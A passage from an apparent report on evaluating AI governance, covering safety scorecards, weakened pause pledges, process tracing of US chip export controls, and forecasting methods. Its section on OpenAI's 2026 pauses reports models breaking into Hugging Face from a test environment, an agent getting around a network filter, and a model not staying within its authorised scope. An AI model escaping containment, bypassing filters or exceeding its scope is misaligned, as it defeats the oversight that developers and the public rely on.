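| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
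| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded twice, four had their grades fall and one had its grade rise, but letter grades can make a small difference look large. On the American scale the institute uses, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. The number of indicators also varies between editions. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition with 33.

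#### When the promise changes

METR counts version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy among those that set conditions for halting a model's development. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). METR's entry for Anthropic was therefore out of date within three months.

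The revision also changed what counts as compliance for Anthropic. Continuing to train a model without adequate safeguards because a rival was close behind would have broken the company's policy in January 2026 but could have complied with it in March. An auditor who checked the company only against its own policy would report an improvement even if its conduct stayed the same.

Anthropic's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute stayed at C+ after the change, although the reviewers noticed it. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that reviewers accused them of "moving goalposts". METR had counted all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. That count would fall to four if they had all deleted those conditions, but could stay at eight if they had only weakened them.

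Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests, based on the institute's findings, that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. That is a reasonable reading of the texts, but it doesn't establish whether the pledges had an effect while they lasted. For example, a pledge to pause may have made a company more careful for two years even if the company never paused.

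### First studies under the new laws

When a large developer materially changes one of these policies, California's SB 53 requires it to publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons. The EU code requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether readers can use a developer's own account of a revision to find out what changed. It is one of the few studies so far that are relevant to how developers behave under these rules.

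Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and classified a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment or how binding it was. In their own accounts, the developers failed to fully identify 64% of the material changes (confidence interval 59% to 69%). For 30%, they didn't even mention the type of commitment affected. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers failed to fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

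This is good evidence of change in the documents, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. As Zhu points out, neither regime requires developers to list each change. The study also can't show an effect of the laws, because all its comparisons are descriptive.

The classification also deserves some caution. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round, although Anthropic's policy is in the collection. Later runs of the same model agreed well with each other but may share the same mistakes, and no person other than Zhu independently checked the classification.

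One of Zhu's observations is better evidence than any of the percentages that SB 53 had an effect. Anthropic now also publishes a separate compliance document, whose list of changes goes back to December 2025, the month before the law took effect. In it, Anthropic promises an explained list of changes within 30 days of any material update, in almost the same words as the law. Anthropic probably wouldn't have written that sentence without SB 53. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check its account of what changed.

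Other studies assess developers' conduct less directly. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law itself against ten principles and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intent". *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines references to the EU's AI Act in the descriptions that accompany models and datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. Only two descriptions pointed out possible violations, but this is weak evidence of compliance because publishers have little reason to report their own violations.

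SB 53 could also encourage weaker promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less, which might raise its compliance score while making its policy worse.

### What the scores measure

Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator in the White House study, and they agreed on 75.6%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two researchers who each awarded points at random in 53% of cases, roughly the final average, would still agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is about (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51, where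 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company. That is mediocre agreement for a scorecard that ranks companies, since Google finished only one indicator ahead of Microsoft. They settled every disagreement by discussion, and they blame much of it on the vague wording of the promises. Raters of the 2025 transparency index agreed on 89.4% of scores, which gives a kappa of about 0.78 by the same method, probably partly because its questions were more specific.

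Even perfect agreement between two raters would show only that they had read a document the same way. Disclosure is useful to a legislator as an intermediate outcome only if developers that disclose more are also less likely to cause harm. The transparency index gives some reason to doubt this. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, but Wan and colleagues find that developers are most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train. If those are also the most dangerous models, the top of the ranking provides little information about where the danger is. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for its preparations against existential risks.

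Nobody can directly test whether scores predict the worst harms, because there are only nine companies and no catastrophes. An evaluator could check whether scores predict something more frequent, such as how long a developer takes to fix a fault that outsiders report. A correlation across nine companies would be imprecise, but finding none at all would be a reason not to base a law on the score.

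Companies can also raise their scores without changing the conduct a scorecard is meant to measure. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no published security measures for model weights at 11 of 16 companies. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to the index. The two lists of companies differ, but the index clearly got some companies to write about their security. Those companies may have disclosed more without making their weights any harder to steal.

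Companies also score higher when they cooperate with the researchers. After seeing their initial results in 2025, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Some of this was information the researchers had missed, so the final scores are probably more accurate. But a company that can spare staff to work on the index will look more transparent than one that can't. The Future of Life Institute's survey could affect grades in a similar way. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition, so a change in their grades may partly reflect what the reviewers learned from their answers.

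### The smallest useful additions

The easiest improvement is to add a baseline. For the White House study, someone could score each company on the same 30 indicators, using documents it published before the day it signed. That would take another 480 scores. Many old documents still exist, and Zhu recovered fourteen files from the Internet Archive, which stores past versions of web pages. The raters shouldn't know a document's date when they score it, because someone who expects the promises to have worked may read the later ones more generously.

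A baseline would show whether the companies' conduct changed, but not whether their promises caused the change, since the whole industry may have been improving. The scorer could therefore add, for comparison, practices that the companies never promised, such as publishing the energy use of their models. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Practices | Before signing | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
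| Promised | 45% | 53% | +8 points |
| Not promised | 30% | 36% | +6 points |

The invented companies score 53% on their promises, but at most 8 points of that are new, and the difference-in-differences is only 2 points. This comparison doesn't need any companies outside the agreement, but it assumes that promised and unpromised practices would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful if companies promised what they already planned to do. It also fails if they moved staff from one kind of practice to the other.

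Scoring companies that didn't sign would give limited help with the first problem. Apple could serve as a control until July 2024, but with 15 signatories and one control, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.063. A similar comparison for SB 53 would be even weaker, because the law covers only five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and the companies it exempts make poor controls.

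When an index changes its rubric, researchers can score one year under both versions. For the transparency index, they would apply the 91 discontinued or altered indicators from 2024 to the nine companies that returned in 2025. This would add 819 scores to the 1,300 they assigned. They could then report how much of the fall in scores came from the new rubric and how much from changes in the companies' conduct.

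Finally, an auditor with confidential access could check a random sample of the scores, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the pollution readings. Checking six of the 30 indicators at each of the 16 companies would take 96 checks. These would show how often companies scored zero for practices they actually had, or earned points for practices with no substance. California officials could start with a smaller step, comparing the risk summaries that large developers already send the state with what the companies tell the public.

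## Tracing causes within one case, with chip export controls as the example

A scorecard can show that a developer changed its conduct, but rarely why. An evaluator can look for the reason by studying that developer closely and checking for the traces each possible cause would have left. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. It needs no comparison group, so it works for a single company or state. But it relies heavily on judgement, because the evaluator has to decide how probable each trace would be under each explanation.

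### How one memo changes a probability

Suppose developer A, one of the six invented companies, releases a model three months late in 2028, its first year of compulsory audits. To find out whether the audit rule contributed to the delay, the evaluator first lists other possible causes, such as a chip shortage, a fault that A's own engineers found, or a plan to launch the model with a new product.

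Before opening the files, she then works out what evidence each reason would have left. If the rule mattered, A should have changed its schedule after the auditors raised a problem, and its engineers should have spent the extra months on that problem. If A was short of chips, training should have finished late, and there should be anxious emails to suppliers.

She finds a memo in which a manager names the rule as the reason for the delay. She puts the probability of finding such a memo at 0.4 if the rule mattered, since managers don't write everything down, and at 0.05 if it didn't. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, here 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. If she started with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, the odds are now 8 to 1 and the probability is 8/9, or about 0.89.

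If she searches all of A's files and finds no such memo, the ratio is (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.63, and her probability falls from 0.5 to 0.39. It falls only a little because companies often act on a rule without anyone writing a memo about it.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence of this kind into four tests. The table gives an invented example of each for developer A, again starting from a probability of 0.5.

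| Test | Trace | Probability of the trace if the rule mattered | If it didn't | New probability if she finds it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A's chief executive praised audits in a speech | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | Auditors raised a problem before A changed its schedule | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | A manager's memo names the rule | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
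| Doubly decisive | Full minutes of the decision give the rule as the reason | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a claim, but passing one does little to confirm it. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, though its absence does little to weaken it. Doubly decisive evidence, which supports one explanation and rules out the others, would settle most arguments, but evaluators rarely have it, according to the guidance website BetterEvaluation.

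In Collier's table, passing a hoop test is necessary for a claim and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient, though he adds that readers shouldn't take this rigidly. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdrew his similar wording because no evidence justifies complete certainty. Developer A, for instance, might fail the hoop test because it delayed the model, expecting auditors to object.

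Using the likelihood ratio also helps avoid the common mistake of counting everything that fits a claim as support for it. Suppose A's engineers fixed many faults during the extra months. This fits the claim that audits mattered, and its probability if that claim is true is perhaps 0.6. But if the real reason for the extra months was a fault the engineers had found themselves, the probability might be 0.9. The ratio is 0.67, which lowers the probability that audits mattered from 0.5 to 0.40.

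Readers can use the same arithmetic to check someone else's confidence. Few documents are informative enough to justify raising confidence in a theory from 40% to 95%. Bennett calculates that a researcher who does so must believe the evidence was just over 28 times as likely if the theory was true as if it was false.

Bayes' theorem in this simple form requires a claim and its rivals to be mutually exclusive, but often they aren't. A could have been both short of chips and worried about its auditors. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together. The evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by stating her claim as a counterfactual, for example that without the rule A would have released the model at least a month earlier. That claim is either true or false, whatever else contributed to the delay. The size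 of the rule's effect is harder to establish. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from a development research institute, notes that the method can explain how a cause worked but can't estimate an intervention's net effect.

### Did export controls slow Chinese AI?

In October 2022, the United States barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has tightened the rules several times since. A synthetic control would help little in measuring their effect, because no weighted average of other countries resembles China. The claim to trace is that the best Chinese models of late 2026 would have been more capable without the controls. This is true only if the controls left China with fewer advanced chips, the shortage left Chinese developers with less computing power for training, and the lack of computing power delayed or weakened their best models.

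#### Chips sold, smuggled and made at home

Nvidia's H20 chip is the closest thing to a smoking gun for the effect on chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed this weaker chip to comply with the controls, and would hardly have done so for any other reason. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between 2024 and April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for them too, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts their combined computing power at about 220,000 *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second.

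Smugglers probably brought in more than that. Epoch AI added up alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the total to about 530,000. Multiplying the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power, and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

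The two calculations agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they share some of the same chips and news reports. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of diversion investigators detect, for which Epoch AI's median guess is 25%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds evidence from trade records, which weren't compiled to make a point about smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

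Smuggling is evidence both for and against the effectiveness of the controls. Epoch AI notes that sellers of smuggled chips may have charged 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which few people would pay for chips they could easily buy legally. This suggests that the controls made chips scarcer in China, although a worldwide shortage would also have raised prices. But each smuggled chip offsets some of the computing power that China lost to the controls.

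China's own factories have filled little of the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The controls also contribute to this shortage, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking technology, as BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, points out.

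Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the export controls coincided with faster chip production in China. Without the controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought more from Nvidia and less from Huawei. Nvidia's lost sales therefore overstate how much the controls reduced China's total chip supply.

#### Computing power for training

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that China had 15% of the total performance in its dataset in March 2025, against about 75% for the United States. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and a computer's location doesn't show who uses it.

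That last point matters because Chinese companies could legally rent chips they couldn't import. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, accessed remotely, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provided 24% of China's AI computing power. *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor site, gives the think tank's estimate for smuggled chips as 22%. If these estimates are right, nearly half of China's AI computing power came through channels that the controls had failed to close.

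The United States moved to close the rental route on 16 November 2026. Data centres abroad now need an American licence to provide Chinese clients with large amounts of computing power. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting China's ability to train its best models on American chips. The controls had been in force for four years by then, so for most of that time they restricted some ways of getting computing power but left rental as a legal alternative.

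The export controls could still have reduced China's total computing power by a lot. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a policy brief from an American think tank, looks at sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20. It projects that sales at the maximum the United States was prepared to allow would raise China's computing power in 2026 by more than 250%, to over three and a half times the level otherwise projected. This depends on Chinese companies being able and allowed to buy that many.

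#### What Chinese developers say

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". The Straits Times reported that he expected Tencent to need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres.

Executives have legal reasons not to mislead investors, so these statements are better evidence than a conference speech. However, an executive who already expects a model to be late has a reason to blame Washington. The statements support the step from computing power to models, because Lau connects having less computing power with model delays. They are weaker evidence about the years before November 2026, because if losing rented chips is a serious setback, renting them must have reduced the effect of the earlier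 controls.

#### How far Chinese models are behind

In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a joint test comparing the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of leading American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results.

| Cyber task | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
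| Running their own code on the target, out of 41 exploit tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison measures maximum ability on cyber tasks only, not the performance of the products customers use. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is real but narrowing.

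Such a gap is only weak evidence that the controls had an effect. American developers were already ahead in 2022 and have had more money, so they would probably be ahead in 2026 even without the controls. If the probability of a gap is 0.95 when the controls have an effect and 0.8 when they don't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The narrowing of the gap is some evidence against a large effect, but the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

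### Other explanations for the same record

Efficiency gains, stockpiles and distillation could explain why Chinese models stayed close to the frontier despite the US export controls. A chip shortage that people attribute to the controls could instead be the result of Chinese government policy.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (*Whack-a-Chip*, 2024) argue that hardware controls are futile because better software makes up for weaker chips. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a November 2024 model that Tencent trained on H20 chips, which the controls permitted. It performed as well as leading openly released models on several tests.

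Tencent had named the chips itself, but Gupta and colleagues also checked how much they could have learned about the chips from its published code alone. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia's older chips don't support, and a feature that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre chips. Together, these clues ruled out all but a few modern data-centre models. The code is strong evidence for process tracing because the engineers wrote it to train a model, not to persuade an evaluator.

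The example establishes that a developer could train a good model on permitted chips, but the controls may still have put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. American developers can use the same techniques, and if a technique doubles what every chip can do, a company with a fifth of its rival's chips still has a fifth of its rival's computing power. The case against the controls is stronger if scarcity led Chinese developers to techniques they would otherwise have missed, as Hugging Face and BOFIT suggest. But rivals can copy those techniques once the developers publish them.

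Stockpiles would have delayed any effect of the controls. China could legally buy Nvidia's A100 chip for about two years before October 2022, and Gupta and colleagues describe how companies bought extra chips whenever they expected new restrictions. An evaluator who found no slowdown in 2023 would therefore have learned little about whether the controls worked. If stockpiles were the main reason for the lack of a slowdown, the effect should have grown as those chips aged.

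*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank in Washington, stresses that developers often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. It uses the term *adversarial distillation* for extracting a US system's abilities at scale, without permission, in order to build models for a foreign adversary. If Chinese developers did this, their models' scores would have stayed close to American ones even if the controls had seriously slowed their own research. Their models should then be furthest behind in the abilities they copied least, but outsiders don't know which abilities those are.

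Chinese government policy is the strongest rival explanation for the chip shortage of 2026. According to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, Chinese authorities have told companies to avoid Nvidia hardware. The Straits Times, citing Reuters, reports that the authorities also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 does roughly as many calculations per second as an H100, so this shipment would have added nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The US had licensed some H200 sales, so its export controls can't be the only cause of the shortage.

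But The Decoder also reports that Beijing has made independence from Nvidia a priority since the first American restrictions in 2022, so its reluctance to admit the H200s may be partly an effect of the controls. Scarce capital is another rival explanation. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan attributes the Chinese industry's focus on efficiency partly to limited access to capital and computing power. A company that can't afford a huge data centre won't build one even if Nvidia is free to sell it chips.

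The evidence gets weaker with each step. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that the controls reduced the supply of chips, 80% sure that this left developers with less computing power for training, and 80% sure that this in turn delayed or weakened their best models. Her probability for the whole claim is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 61%. That seems about right for the period before November 2026. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, and the best argument against a large effect is that the leading companies could legally rent the computing power they needed. The evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of the delay in months.

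Knowing how the controls affected the best models also wouldn't show whether they achieved their wider purpose. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that even successful controls on training might not stop China from gaining an advantage through data from its factories, because open models need less computing power to use.

### Contribution, elimination and combinations of conditions

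White and Phillips found the same core method in several approaches to small samples, two of which are closely related to process tracing. In *contribution analysis*, an evaluator tries to show that a programme was one of the causes of an outcome. She writes down the steps by which the programme should work, gathers evidence on each step and on outside influences, and then looks for more evidence on the points a critic would challenge. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, object that approaches like this offer little guidance on how strongly the data support such a claim. They add process-tracing tests and Bayesian updating to provide that guidance.

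In *general elimination*, the evaluator lists every plausible cause and the evidence it typically leaves, then crosses out the causes whose evidence is missing. Gupta and colleagues did much the same when they narrowed down the possibilities for Tencent's chips. The method works less well for the effect of the export controls, because efficiency gains, distillation and Beijing's policy have all left evidence and can't be crossed out. It also fails if the true cause isn't on the list.

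*Qualitative comparative analysis* compares several cases. The evaluator codes each case as yes or no on a few conditions and on the outcome, then looks for combinations of conditions that always occur with the outcome. For example, to explain why some developers delay a release, she might code whether an audit law applies, whether the developer had a serious incident in the past year, whether a rival is close behind, and whether most of its customers are companies. If two developers both delayed and differ only in whether a rival is close behind, she can drop that condition from the explanation.

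Four yes-or-no conditions make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Six developers can fill at most six of them, leaving at least ten empty, and those ten could have turned out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If each developer has a different combination, no two cases can contradict each other, so the evaluator will find an explanation that fits perfectly even if every developer decided by tossing a coin.

Two conditions give only four combinations, which six cases could fill, but she would then have to ignore most of what might matter. A more flexible version, fuzzy-set analysis, lets a case partly meet a condition. According to another article in the same 2014 issue as Bennett's, this version depends on many assumptions, and its results can be badly wrong if they fail.

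### Invented numbers, selected documents and hindsight

Critics of Bayesian process tracing object that evaluators make up the probabilities, and its supporters largely agree. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, accept that nobody can specify these probabilities unambiguously, but think writing them down reveals where people disagree. The table gives invented likelihood ratios from two evaluators of the export controls, who both start from a probability of 0.5.

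| Evidence | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers charged well above the list price | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Tencent expects less computing power to delay its models | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Chinese models were behind American ones in 2026 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| The gap was narrowing | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Beijing held back 600,000 H200s | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| All five multiplied | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Final probability | 0.73 | 0.28 |

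Using the same five facts, one evaluator is fairly confident that the controls worked and the other is fairly confident that they didn't. The table shows that their disagreement comes mainly from the narrowing gap. If the second evaluator accepted 0.8 for that line, her probability would rise from 0.28 to 0.44. They would do better to study why the gap narrowed than to keep arguing about smuggling.

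Starting probabilities cause a similar dispute. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, suggest reporting the likelihood ratios and giving results for several starting points. With the first evaluator's ratios, a reader who starts at 0.2 ends at 0.40, and one who starts at 0.8 ends at 0.91. (How confident a legislator must be before acting is a separate question.)

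*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) finds the method useful as a framework but argues that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Fairfield and co-authors (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that the critique rested partly on misunderstandings, for example about rival explanations that aren't mutually exclusive. Zaks's warning still seems sound for anyone who reports a result like 0.73 as though it were a measurement.

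Multiplying ratios is also valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new, which is easy to misjudge with news coverage. Reports by Mint, Hürriyet Daily News (*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*) and Singh (*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*) all put remote access at between a quarter and a third of China's computing power, but their figures all come from the Institute for Progress. An evaluator who started at a probability of 0.5 and gave each report a ratio of 2 would reach 0.89, when a single estimate justifies only 0.67.

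#### Who chose the documents

The memo at developer A raised the probability that the rule mattered to 0.89 because such a memo would be rare if it hadn't. Suppose, however, that A is lobbying against audits and its managers blame the rule for delays whether or not it caused them. If the probability of such a memo when the rule had no effect is 0.3 instead of 0.05, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.3, and the probability that the rule mattered is only 0.57.

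A company can also withhold documents. If A's lawyers pass on only one relevant memo in ten, finding none lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.49, whereas finding none in an open search lowers it to 0.39. The evaluator therefore has to know how the documents reached her before deciding how much weight to give them.

The best remedy is legal access to internal records. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. These allegations are unproven, but investigators with legal powers can find transactions that no company would publish. Auditors of AI developers would need similar powers, such as a right to search messages about release decisions.

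#### Predictions before the outcome

Almost any explanation sounds probable in hindsight. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, supporters of the controls will think the November 2026 rule was obviously responsible, and if the models don't fall behind, critics will find it obvious that controls never work. Evaluators can prevent much of this by writing down beforehand what each explanation predicts.

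The new rule is a good opportunity to trace causes within one case. Mint reports that companies already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those clients. The German investor article relays a prediction that Moonshot's interval between major models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* says DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips.

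| Outcome in 2027 | If the rule slows Chinese AI substantially | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K4 appears before April | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V5, trained on Huawei chips, comes close to the best American models | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These probabilities are illustrative, but anyone who publishes their own now can't adjust them later to fit the outcome. If both events happened and were independent, the combined ratio would be (0.15 / 0.5) × (0.1 / 0.3) = 0.1, and a probability of 0.5 would fall to 0.09.

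Even a clear slowdown might not be due to the chip rule, because American companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time. A Shanghai investor quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* calls the two measures together a "total lockdown". An evaluator could look for developers that the two measures affect differently. For example, a company that lost its rented chips but never relied on distillation should slow down only if the rule works.

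As a further safeguard, two researchers can assign likelihood ratios to the same documents without seeing each other's answers and, ideally, without knowing which explanation the evaluator favours. If one gives a memo a ratio of 8 and the other gives it 1.3, the evaluator should report both.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026. In July, it disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI wrongly believed was isolated. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

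A broader pause followed in late September. A few days later, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The incidents could explain these decisions, because engineers who discover that a model has escaped its test environment have good reason to stop. OpenAI's safety policy could also explain them, since it requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In September the company placed a model in its highest category of cyber risk for the first time. Political pressure is another possible explanation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, and the Federal Trade Commission had been examining AI companies for weeks.

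The order of events rules out few causes. The August pause came before Hawley's investigation, so the investigation can't have caused it unless OpenAI saw it coming. The investigation could have influenced the September decisions, but those also followed new incidents. Even the trigger for the September pause is unclear. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the trigger to 20 September, when an AI agent in training got around a network filter. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) connects the pause with incidents over the summer.

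A memo that cites the safety policy wouldn't help much. The probability of such a memo might be 0.9 if the policy mattered and 0.7 if it didn't, since executives who were mainly worried about senators would probably cite the policy too. Finding the memo would then raise the probability that the policy mattered from 0.5 to only 0.56. A message showing that safety staff invoked the policy but executives refused to pause until a senator called would be far more informative.

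Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause, but in August, after incidents of its own, it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company can evidently pause part of its work without having firmly promised to, which makes the incidents a more plausible main cause at OpenAI as well. But both companies faced the same political pressure that summer, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the politics.

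All of the explanations could also be true. An incident may have started the discussion, the policy may have given staff an argument, and the prospect of a Senate hearing may have persuaded executives to accept it. The evaluator would then have to ask whether OpenAI would have paused without the policy, and the answer might differ between August and September.

California may hold some of the evidence. If the September incident met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 September, the company had to report it to the state by 5 October. An evaluator with access to that report could compare it with internal messages from the days before the pause to find out who first proposed stopping and what reason they gave.

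## Forecasts, expert judgement and simulation games

No one can observe whether OpenAI would have paused its training in September 2026 without a safety policy, and anyone who judges this now already knows what the company did. Judgements recorded before the event are made without that knowledge.

Forecasts can supply a missing counterfactual in two ways. Forecasters can predict what will happen without a policy, and the evaluator can later compare the prediction with what happened under the policy. Or they can make *conditional forecasts*, one for a future with the policy and one for a future without it, before anyone knows whether it will be adopted. Neither method needs a comparison group, so an evaluator can use either for a law that covers every frontier developer.

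### Predicting a year without audits

Suppose that in 2026, before anyone expects an audit law, a group of forecasters predicts how many incidents the six invented developers will have in total in 2028. Their median is 33, and they put an 80% probability on 22 to 46. A legislature then makes audits compulsory for all six, and the developers have 21 incidents in 2028. The estimated effect is 21 − 33 = −12, or two fewer incidents per developer. The forecasters had given about a 10% chance to fewer than 22 incidents, so luck could still explain the drop.

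The forecast has the same role as the extended trend in an interrupted time series, but forecasters can use information that past counts don't contain, such as an announced release or a new training method. The evaluator could also rank the forecast's error among the group's earlier errors, though hardly any group has made enough forecasts about AI incidents for that to be useful.

A consistent bias in the forecasts is more dangerous than a wide range. Suppose the forecasters underestimate how fast AI will spread and predict 20 incidents without audits, when 33 would really have occurred. If 21 occur with audits, the audits will seem to have added one incident, although they prevented 12. As a partial check, the evaluator could ask the same people to forecast something that audits can't affect, such as the number of users. If that forecast turns out far too low, the incident forecast probably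 was too.

The timing of a forecast also matters. Once a bill looks likely to pass, forecasters who predict the year without it are describing a future they don't expect. If the bill passes, nobody can check that forecast.

### Why a good law can look dangerous

In conditional forecasting, forecasters consider the futures with and without a policy from the start, but the difference between the two forecasts is usually not the policy's effect.

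Suppose the next generation of AI models is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous. Legislators will learn more about the danger before they vote, and they are more likely to pass an audit law if it is high. The law reduces the risk of a serious incident in both cases.

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
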